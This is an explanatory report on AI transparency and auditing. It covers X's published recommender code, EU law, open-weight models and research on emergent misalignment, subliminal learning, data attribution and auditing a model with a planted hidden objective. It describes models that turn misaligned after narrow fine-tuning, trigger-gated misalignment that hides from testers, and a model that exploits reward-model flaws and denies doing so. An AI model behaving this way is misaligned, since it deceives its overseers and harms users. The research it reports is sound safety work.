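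Their own findings are similarly limited to what the released code would do, since they do not know what X's computers are doing. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code and let third parties verify that it matches the running system. Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The August release did include the coefficients, so outsiders can now see which behavior the rewritten system rewards, if the published numbers are the ones X uses.

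X has Grok label each post once and stores the result. Even if X published the model in full, an auditor who ran it on the same post with the same instructions might get a different label. To investigate a particular decision, the auditor would need the stored label as well as the model.

### What a user can find out

A user whose posts suddenly stop reaching people has a complaint much like CK's, and publishing a ranking formula doesn't answer it. X therefore began testing a page called "Under the Hood" alongside the August release. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file about how the ranking system has affected their account and posts.

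Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) objects that the file contains mostly totals in a raw data format. A user may learn that X applied a spam label to some posts last month without learning which feature of those posts caused it. Social Media Today reported Coleman's suggestion that users give a language model the source code and their account data and ask what limits their reach. The answer might help, but it would be a guess about Phoenix made without access to its weights.

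### What European law can require from X

X published its code voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act, which sets rules for online platforms, requires X to publish less than that but may require it to disclose more confidentially.

Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and explain why some count more than others, but they don't have to publish code or coefficients. A description such as "We show you posts that you are likely to engage with" would be true of almost any version of X's feed since 2023. Bekavac and Mayer think that if X selects evergreen content, this would plausibly count as a main parameter and X would have to disclose it.

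Article 40 is more useful to auditors. It lets vetted researchers request non-public data from very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks such as harm to elections or minors. The national regulator approves the researchers and sends the request to the platform. The platform can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but must then propose another way to provide the information. The Act doesn't mention source code, but nothing in the article excludes it. Regulators can also demand that a platform explain the design and logic of its recommender.

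The list of dead ends helps researchers make precise requests. If they ask X for "the algorithm", they are likely to get a refusal or promotional material. But a researcher who knows that the ranking model takes the checkmark as an input can ask X for the scores of a sample of posts with the checkmark switched on and off, and everything else unchanged. The same kind of test works for loan applications, and it doesn't require X to hand over the model.

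The European Commission can compel X to disclose more than it has published. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and requested internal documents about the recommender in January 2025. In January 2026 it extended the investigation to cover whether X had properly assessed the risks of its recommender, including the switch to a Grok-based system. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches involving the misleading design of the blue checkmark, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not for how X ranks posts.

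### What open weights reveal

An open-weight model gives outsiders the trained weights, which X withholds. DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, is a leading example. Anyone with enough hardware can run it on inputs of their choice, record its internal activity, fine-tune it, and keep a copy so that another team can repeat a test years later. Karvonen and Marks needed this kind of access to reduce bias in their resume experiment.

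Published weights also help outsiders check companies that offer the model as a service. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models by comparing their outputs with those of the weights Meta had released. The outputs of 11 services differed by more than chance would explain, perhaps because some had compressed the model to save money. Nobody can run this comparison on X's feed without the production model.

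Published weights are less useful for answering questions about training. DeepSeek's earlier model R1 avoided some topics that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or gave the government's position on them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity fine-tuned the published weights and released a version that answered questions about these topics. Outsiders could therefore use the weights to demonstrate the behavior and largely change it, but not to establish whether it came from the web text, the sample conversations or the scoring in reinforcement learning, or who at DeepSeek had decided on it.

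Outsiders can sometimes infer what was in the training data. In 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the first 60 percent of each problem in a popular mathematics test. It completed 54.6 percent of the problems exactly, but none of those published after its release. The model had almost certainly seen the older test, so its high scores on that test are weak evidence of its ability.

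That method works when a model has memorized a text, but most documents leave a much fainter trace. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested several techniques for detecting whether a language model had trained on a given document, and in most settings they barely beat guessing. The researchers could measure this only because the models' training data was public. A writer who wants to know whether DeepSeek trained on her essays will usually have to ask the company.

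### What a fully open model adds

Developers of fully open models also publish the data and training code. Besides K2-Horizon, prominent examples are OLMo 3, from the American nonprofit Ai2, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, both from 2025.

The writer could search such a model's training data. With OLMo, she could also start from an answer and use OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match parts of the model's output word for word, usually within seconds. Its developers warn that a match doesn't prove the passage caused the output, since the model might have written the same words without it. Establishing the cause takes an experiment, such as retraining the model without the passage, which is practical only for small models or the later stages of training.

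Open data also let outsiders check a developer's promises. Apertus's developers state that they removed the pages of websites that had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the owner opted out. Website owners can check this claim against the published data, but they cannot check the same promise from a developer that releases a model's weights without its training data.

| Can an outsider... | X's newer repository | DeepSeek-V4 | OLMo 3 |
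|---|---|---|---|
| run the full trained model? | Apparently not, only a small one | Yes | Yes |
| examine its internal activity? | Only in the small one | Yes | Yes |
| read the code that trained it? | Yes, according to Antipov | No | Yes |
| search its training data? | No | No | Yes |
| compare versions saved during training? | No | No | Yes |
| read how a company uses it in a product? | Mostly, if the code is the code X runs | No | No |

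The last row, on the system around the model, is easy to overlook. A bank might run OLMo 3 with secret instructions and a secret cutoff for approving loans. Although the model is as open as a model can be, a rejected applicant would not know how the bank had used it. X's code has gaps, but it does describe the system around the model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Few models are fully open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major AI developers on whether they meet 100 criteria for disclosure. In its first edition, in October 2023, ten developers met an average of 57 percent of the criteria for access to the model but only 20 percent of those for disclosing its training data.

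The index's average total score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, published that December. The researchers had added new companies and made the questions harder, which may explain part of the drop. They again found that companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI had the lowest score, 14. xAI's score is based on its disclosures about its language model Grok. X's recommender code is published in a repository under xAI's name, so a company can be unusually open about one system and unusually secretive about another.

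Publishing weights didn't guarantee a high score either. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all published theirs but disclosed little about how they had made their models. The index counts disclosures without checking whether they are true, and a fully open release from a small institute can let readers examine directly what a high-scoring company only describes in prose.

### How much companies should disclose

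In January 2026, X cited "security reasons" for withholding its coefficients, presumably meaning that people would use them to manipulate the feed. It published them seven months later, so it can't have considered the risk prohibitive. Manipulation is still a real problem. Mick, an X user who reads each release with Claude's help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X added labels in November for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, a post labeled as fishing for replies gets no credit for predicted replies. But people fished for replies long before they knew the coefficient, and someone who knows that a reply counts 5 can't tell from that how to write a post for which Phoenix predicts replies.

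According to the same thread, by December X had raised the coefficient for a like from 0.5 to 0.708 and made "not interested" count more heavily against a post. If that is right, X is updating the public numbers as it changes the system, as Bekavac and Mayer recommend. But Mick also found that one switch for the new labels is missing from the public code, so outsiders still can't confirm that the rule is in force.

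Spam and abuse filters are a harder case, because a spammer with the exact rule and the model can test messages until one gets through. It makes sense to give the details of these filters to vetted researchers or a regulator and publish only the error rates. The public needs to know how often X removes legitimate posts, and spammers gain little from that number.

Privacy is the best argument for withholding X's training data, which record what millions of people read, liked and reported. Removing their names wouldn't be enough, since a person's pattern of likes can identify them. Synthetic data protect users, but auditors can't use them to find bias in the real data. Article 40 addresses this by letting researchers study real data under supervision without publishing them. The privacy argument is weaker for language models trained mostly on public web pages, though those pages also contain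 personal information, which a searchable copy makes easier to find.

Companies also invoke trade secrets, and a competitor could learn something from a full account of how a model was made. But the claim covers very different kinds of information. X lost no obvious advantage by publishing its coefficients, perhaps because a rival can't copy X's users. DeepSeek gives away its finished models but keeps its training data secret, so it evidently considers the data more valuable or riskier to reveal. Publishing a list of sources can invite lawsuits from their owners, for example, but the public has little reason to accept secrecy on that ground. The Court of Justice's solution in CK's case, in which a judge or regulator sees the secret and decides how much to pass on, could also work for training data.

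Open weights carry a risk that published code mostly doesn't, because a developer can't recall them and users can remove a model's refusals with a modest amount of fine-tuning. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, this is a strong reason to give auditors access without letting everyone download it, but it doesn't justify withholding information about how the model was made. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far longer than models with safeguards added after training. If a developer claims to have filtered its data this way, whether its weights are safe to publish depends partly on whether the claim is true, so someone outside the company has to be able to check it.

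## Fine-tuning experiments with results that the data did not reveal

Two experiments from 2025 illustrate Stein and Raidl's point that someone can have a full record of a training run without understanding it. In each, researchers fine-tuned a model on a dataset small enough for a person to read in full, and the model acquired behavior that no example in the dataset contained.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

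In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole the answer didn't mention. When asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. On eight questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning that another model rated them below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. GPT-4o had given no such answers before the fine-tuning.

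The researchers had picked those eight questions because they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. The later version in *Nature* (2026) reports rates of up to 50 percent.

The effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code. It also largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. A reviewer scanning the two insecure datasets for vulnerabilities would have found the same ones in both. In another variant, the model learned to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger. It then gave misaligned answers to other questions almost only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have missed the problem.

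### Directions that resemble a character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that fine-tuning on bad advice also causes it. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice told them to rob a bank.

The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many directions that people can try to interpret. They call one of these directions the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is active mostly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

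One suggested explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. When the model is fine-tuned on bad advice, strengthening a malicious character makes that advice more probable and so lowers the loss. But the character's other habits then show up in answers about other subjects. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in several models. Training on bad data strengthened features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those linked to refusal and empathetic language.

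If this is right, the relevant structure should exist before anyone fine-tunes the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for it in an untouched Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The model read identical answers after descriptions of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and Nadaf recorded the difference in its internal activity. The differences lay along much the same few directions in four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so these directions affect more than the unwanted side effect.

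*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that these results are ordinary generalization. In 12 models, how badly a model behaved on a question correlated with the distance between that question and the fine-tuning data, as measured in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. But a person can't determine that distance from the dataset alone, because it depends on the model.

### Where the effect fails to appear

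Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They reproduced the original result on GPT-4o. They trained each open-weight model with two random seeds, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than versions trained on secure code both times. Three others did so with only one seed.

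They also found that larger models were more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight models on 13 datasets, found no clear relationship with size. It also warns that a low overall rate can hide large shifts in a single behavior such as deception. The disagreement may therefore come partly from what each team measured.

Even the security-class control doesn't give the same result in every model. In Nadaf's model, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 percent of cases, and training on the same code presented as educational led to them in 4.5 to 8.0 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that part of the reported effect may come from superficial features of the datasets and tests. Emergent misalignment is real in some important models, but a model trained on bad code will not necessarily show it.

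### A preference passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues studied distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher". They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, changed little.

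Misalignment spread in the same way. This teacher was a model fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers nearly 10 percent of the time.

*Nature* published a later version in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with smaller open-weight models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), because the interface the original team used to fine-tune OpenAI's models is no longer available. Each student trained on 10,000 lists. When the teacher's instructions expressed love for Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But the effect varied a great deal. Some students named their teacher's favorite animal less often than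 the control did, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

Reading the lists would not have revealed the teacher's bias. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick out the biased teacher's list about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Why the starting model matters

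In the original experiments, the preference mostly failed to transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights. The teacher takes one gradient step toward a trait, and the student takes one step toward copying the teacher's outputs on any inputs. If the steps are small enough, the student's step either strengthens the trait or leaves it practically unchanged.

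A model with two weights shows how. Its score for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Let $(1,0)$ stand for a question about owls and $(1,2)$ for a number task. Both models start at $(0,0)$, and learning to love owls moves the teacher to $(1,0)$. This changes its score on the number task from 0 to 1. The student sees only the number task and takes one step toward the teacher's score, with a learning rate of 0.1:

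$$(0,0) + 0.1 \times (1 - 0) \times (1,2) = (0.1,\ 0.2)$$

The student's owl score rises from 0 to 0.1 because both inputs use the weight $w_1$. If the student starts at $(0,2)$ instead, it scores 4 on the number task, so copying the teacher lowers its weights to $(-0.3, 1.4)$. Its owl score then falls to −0.3, away from the teacher's.

The theorem covers a single step. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes, it does not guarantee that later steps keep pulling in the same direction. It also does not establish how strong the pull is. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals and had students copy only their outputs on handwritten digits. In a small conventional network, the student picked up about 41 percent of the teacher's rate of confusion. In two convolutional networks,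 a type designed for images, it picked up almost none, because the change in the teacher barely affected the teacher's outputs on digits.

A shared start is not strictly necessary either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned thousands of small students on number lists from biased teachers and counted how many favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of small open research models. Its last row covers pairs that combine Pythia with the OLMo family.

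| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models is thus possible but usually weak in this setting. When the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every next token, a common method in industry, student-teacher pairs with a shared starting point had no consistent advantage over unrelated pairs.

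Researchers disagree about how far these results extend to other kinds of training. Many of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the effect vanished when all the weights were trained. However, Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all 160 million weights of a model.

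Nief and colleagues also found that the preference can depend on the instructions that precede a conversation. One Qwen student said it liked wolves 50.4 percent of the time when given the standard instructions from its training, but only 12.9 percent of the time when given none, close to the original model's 8.9 percent. A test without those instructions would have missed most of the change.

### Predicting the effects before training

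Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, measured how well anyone can predict such effects. They collected over 5,000 questions of the form "Will fine-tuning this model on this dataset significantly increase this kind of misbehavior?", covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior. They knew the answers because they had run the training.

Leading language models did badly when they saw 100 examples from a dataset and had to estimate the probability that fine-tuning on it would increase a particular misbehavior. Given one case where the misbehavior increased and one where it didn't, the best model would assign the first a higher probability about 65 percent of the time, and the worst would do no better than chance. A more elaborate system reached 80 percent. It uses a language model to search the dataset and rate how coherently and how broadly the data pushes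 toward misbehavior. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how the model being fine-tuned behaved before training and how often that misbehavior appeared in earlier runs.

That is useful for deciding which datasets need a closer look, but not for approving a dataset. On a test set in which half the cases showed an increase, the system misclassified about three in ten. The tests also covered only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, and measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the system to filter real training data, models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

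The effects of fine-tuning are easier to predict once some of them have been measured. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on, for example, unsafe medical advice and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about home repairs. On a suitable scale, the rates of unsafe advice in the two areas fell close to a straight line across models of different sizes and makers. When the researchers left a model out and predicted its results from the others, the line typically explained about 67 percent of the variation for unsafe advice and 94 percent for flattery. Exceptions included an OLMo model whose unsafe medical advice rose much less than expected after training on extreme sports. A developer can therefore often estimate how far a problem has spread, but only after training the model and measuring the problem in one area.

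The subject matter of the training data is also a poor guide to where a model will misbehave. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misbehavior spread more evenly across subjects than across tasks. For example, a model trained to be a bad tutor tended to tutor badly in other subjects too.

### Tracing behavior back to the data

A developer who finds bad behavior after training will want to know which examples caused it. Influence functions estimate how the model would change without a given example, so that nobody has to retrain it each time. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017. The estimate is

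$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\; g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_z$$

Here $\Delta L_{\text{test}}$ is how much the loss on a particular output would change if the developer removed the training example $z$, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The list $g_z$ contains the slope of the loss on $z$ for every weight, and $g_{\text{test}}$ contains the same slopes for the output. The Hessian, $H$, contains the rate at which each slope of the average training loss changes as each weight changes. Multiplying $g_z$ by the inverse of $H$ and dividing by $n$ gives the shift in the weights from removing $z$. A positive $\Delta L_{\text{test}}$ means that without $z$ the model would be less likely to produce the output.

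Suppose a model has one weight $w$, always predicts $w$, and has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$ on a case with value $x$. Training it on 1, 2 and 6 gives $w = 3$, their average. The slope of the loss is then $g_z = 3 - 6 = -3$ on the 6 and $g_{\text{test}} = 3 - 1 = 2$ on a new case with value 1. Since $H$ is 1, the formula predicts that removing the 6 would change the loss on the new case by $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 \times (-3) = -2$. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives $w = 1.5$, and the loss falls by 1.875. The estimate is close even though the removed example was a third of the data.

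The formula is harder to apply to large networks. For the largest K2-Horizon model, $H$ would have about $10^{23}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is generally false for neural networks. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic still computed approximate influences for language models with up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share a theme with the output rather than its exact words.

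Other methods cost less. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, leaves out $H$ and adds up the agreement between the two lists of slopes at saved checkpoints:

$$\sum_t \epsilon_t \; g_z(w_t) \cdot g_{\text{test}}(w_t)$$

where $w_t$ are the weights at checkpoint $t$ and $\epsilon_t$ is the learning rate. TRAK, from Sung Min Park and colleagues (2023), compresses the slopes and averages over several trained models. Text search of the kind OLMoTrace performs is faster still, but it finds only matching words, and the lists that taught a model to love owls don't contain the word "owl".

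To check such a method, researchers retrain a model on many different subsets of its data and compare the real changes in its outputs with the predicted ones. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom write in *MAGIC* (2025) that for large neural networks, the predictions of existing methods often correlate only weakly with the real changes. Their method calculates how a small change in the data would have affected the model through every step of a recorded training run. Its predictions were nearly perfect in tests on small networks and on fine-tuning larger ones. Repeating this check on the largest commercial models would be expensive because each comparison requires another training run, so the accuracy of attribution at that scale remains largely unknown.

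Attribution also depends on the training run. If example A came first in the training of the two-weight perceptron, removing it changes the final model, but if B came first, removing A changes nothing. In 2023, Elisa Nguyen, Minjoon Seo and Seong Joon Oh found that in neural networks the influence of a single example is often smaller than the variation caused by the initial weights and the composition of the batches. "This document caused this answer" may therefore be true of one run and false of another on the same data. This is acceptable when investigating a particular model, provided the developer kept the records of its run, but an attribution from one run is weaker evidence that the document is dangerous in general.

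Even a perfect attribution method would have limited value in the owl case, because it would return lists of numbers from which a reader would learn nothing. According to Nief and colleagues, Simon Schrodi's team made more progress by comparing models. They located the few positions where a biased teacher and an unbiased one would choose different numbers. When the student's training skipped those positions, the preference no longer transferred.

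### Comparing checkpoints

Saved checkpoints let a developer find out when a behavior appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein tested about eight checkpoints from each run. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, and its answers to other questions got significantly worse only after that. In five of the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, they could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90 percent of the task performance.

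Their criterion was that tests found no significant difference from a model trained on secure code, which doesn't prove that nothing had changed. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" direction grew stronger when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though their behavioral tests still showed no misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. Comparing internal activity can give an earlier warning than testing answers, at least when researchers already know which direction to watch. *An Emergent Mirage* tested other internal signals and found that none reliably predicted when misalignment would begin.

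Testing only the final model can also miss temporary changes. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked student models' preferences during fine-tuning and found that they often rose sharply and then fell. The preferences shifted even when the teacher model had none, so a developer needs a control run to know which changes the data caused.

### Lineage, updates and repeated tests

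These experiments show why it is a mistake to approve a dataset after only reading it, which implicitly approves it for every model. Lists of numbers that leave Ministral 8B almost unchanged can make a Qwen model express a preference for a particular politician. A reviewer therefore needs to assess the data together with the model that will train on it.

This makes a model's lineage important, meaning the model it started from and the models that generated its training data. Outsiders often can't reconstruct this. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and learned from an OpenAI developer that the two had the same initial weights. Published documentation can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues discovered that some Pythia models documented as having different initial weights actually had the same ones, so they had to train their own models. Releasing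 early checkpoints would let others verify such claims. But separate lineages don't guarantee safety, since some traits also passed between unrelated models.

Test results also go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 small steps, its misalignment score had dropped to 0.1 percent. This is encouraging for repairs, but it also means that a brief update can greatly change a model's behavior, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Developers also monitor training runs, which can catch some problems before a model is finished.

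Users face a related difficulty when they cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behavior. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley named this "update opacity" in 2025. For example, a doctor might learn over a year that a diagnostic program is unreliable on a certain kind of scan. The developer then retrains the program and its average accuracy improves, but the doctor no longer knows when to distrust it. An explanation of the new version's diagnosis doesn't show whether the old version would have given the same one.

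Hatherley discusses several remedies and points out that each has limitations. The developer could explain why the old and new versions give different answers for the same patient, or publish a report on each version's performance. It could also choose updates that preserve the answers the old version got right, so that the doctor's experience remains useful. This last remedy could mean rejecting a more accurate model because it makes new mistakes in cases where the doctor has learned to trust the old one.

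## An audit of a language model with a hidden objective

In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers knew what they had done to each model, but an auditor usually doesn't know what was done to a model. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a blind test of whether auditors can find an objective that someone else trained into a model. Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth was the only team that had neither the model's weights nor its training data.

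### The planted objective and the four teams

The hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 such flaws. According to these documents, reward models favored film recommendations, needless decimal places and chocolate in recipes, whatever the user wanted. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting most of these flaws. The finished model did so in ordinary conversations but did not admit it when asked.

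The model also exploited flaws in reward models that it had only seen described in its training text. This is the main evidence that it had learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models rate highly, and not just a set of odd behaviors.

The four teams had up to three days. Three could inspect the weights and search the training data, and one of these found the objective in 90 minutes. The fourth could only send prompts through an interface, much as a customer would.

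The comparison is suggestive but small. Each winning team had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure may have been partly bad luck.

### Questions, internal activity and training data

Direct questions did not reveal the objective, but some indirect prompts did. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 percent of the samples contained information about the flaws. When they had it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4 percent did. At the lower rate, an auditor would have to read about 83 samples to come across a useful one, and would then have to recognize it.

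Auditors used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona", to look inside the model for patterns of activity linked to reward models. This autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents, so its findings reflected those documents as well as the finished model.

An auditor who noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe could search the training data for it and find a document explaining in plain English why reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success in the experiment relied heavily on samples of the training data.

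Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. This time even the indirect prompts almost never revealed it. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, which had never processed the invented documents, still contained a feature that became active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or quoted a country's population. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. An auditor who didn't might have looked up the feature's usual meaning and ignored it, because in the original Llama it responds mostly to technical content such as chemistry terms.

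### Probes and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents every token by a list of several thousand numbers, its internal activity. A linear probe checks whether a weighted sum of these numbers can reveal something, such as whether a statement is a lie. Researchers record the activity $h$ on examples that they have labeled as lies or honest statements, then fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in

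$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe is cheap and easy to test, but the auditor has to know in advance what to look for. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built such a probe for deception. They set its threshold so that it falsely flagged 1 percent of ordinary conversations, and it detected 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers in their tests. But deceptive answers may be rare in practice, in which case most alarms would be false. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers would produce about 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

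Probes can also fail on kinds of lies they were not trained on. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as probes on four language models that were instructed to lie about simple facts. Given one lie and one honest reply of this kind, the best-equipped probes scored the lie higher about 99 percent of the time. For other kinds of lies, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions, the average was 67 percent, and for one kind the probes' results were close to guessing on two of the models. Training on more examples sometimes made the probes worse at detecting these other lies, probably because they learned details specific to the lies they had seen.

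A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites the activity $h$ as a combination of features from a large dictionary, using as few of them as possible:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\hat{h}$ is the activity rebuilt from the features. The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in rebuilding the activity, the second penalizes using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each feature's direction, a column of $W_d$, has length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the second penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening its direction to compensate.

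Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, $h = (3, 3)$, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The autoencoder could rebuild $h$ by combining a feature pointing along $(1,0)$ with one pointing along $(0,1)$, each at strength 3, for a penalty of 0.6. If the dictionary also has a diagonal feature, the autoencoder could use that feature alone at strength 4.24, for a penalty of 0.42. If the two numbers often rise together, training will tend to create the diagonal feature, and researchers hope that whatever makes the numbers rise together is something a person can name.

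Researchers, or another language model, name a feature in a separate step, by looking at the texts that activate it most and guessing what they have in common. Fine-tuning can give a feature a role that its name doesn't suggest, as happened with the chemistry feature in Llama.

### Circuit tracing and activation oracles

Circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in March 2025, shows how a model gets from one active feature to the next, which a list of features doesn't. For a single prompt, it replaces part of the model's calculation with sparse features and works out how strongly each one affects the others and the output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the resulting diagram led from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, and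 the model answered "Sacramento".

Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to a model with the hidden objective. Features for the reward models' flaws were active whenever a user talked to the assistant, even about unrelated subjects, as if they had become part of the assistant's character. This is a better explanation than a list of habits, but again the researchers already knew the answer. They reported that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

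Another approach is to have a language model describe the activity in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of several models, called oracles, to answer questions about activity recorded from the originals. They rescaled the recorded numbers, added them to the copy's activity at placeholder positions in a prompt, and asked, for example, whether a statement was true. After training on about a million examples of such simple tasks, the oracles could sometimes uncover secrets in fine-tuned models they had never encountered.

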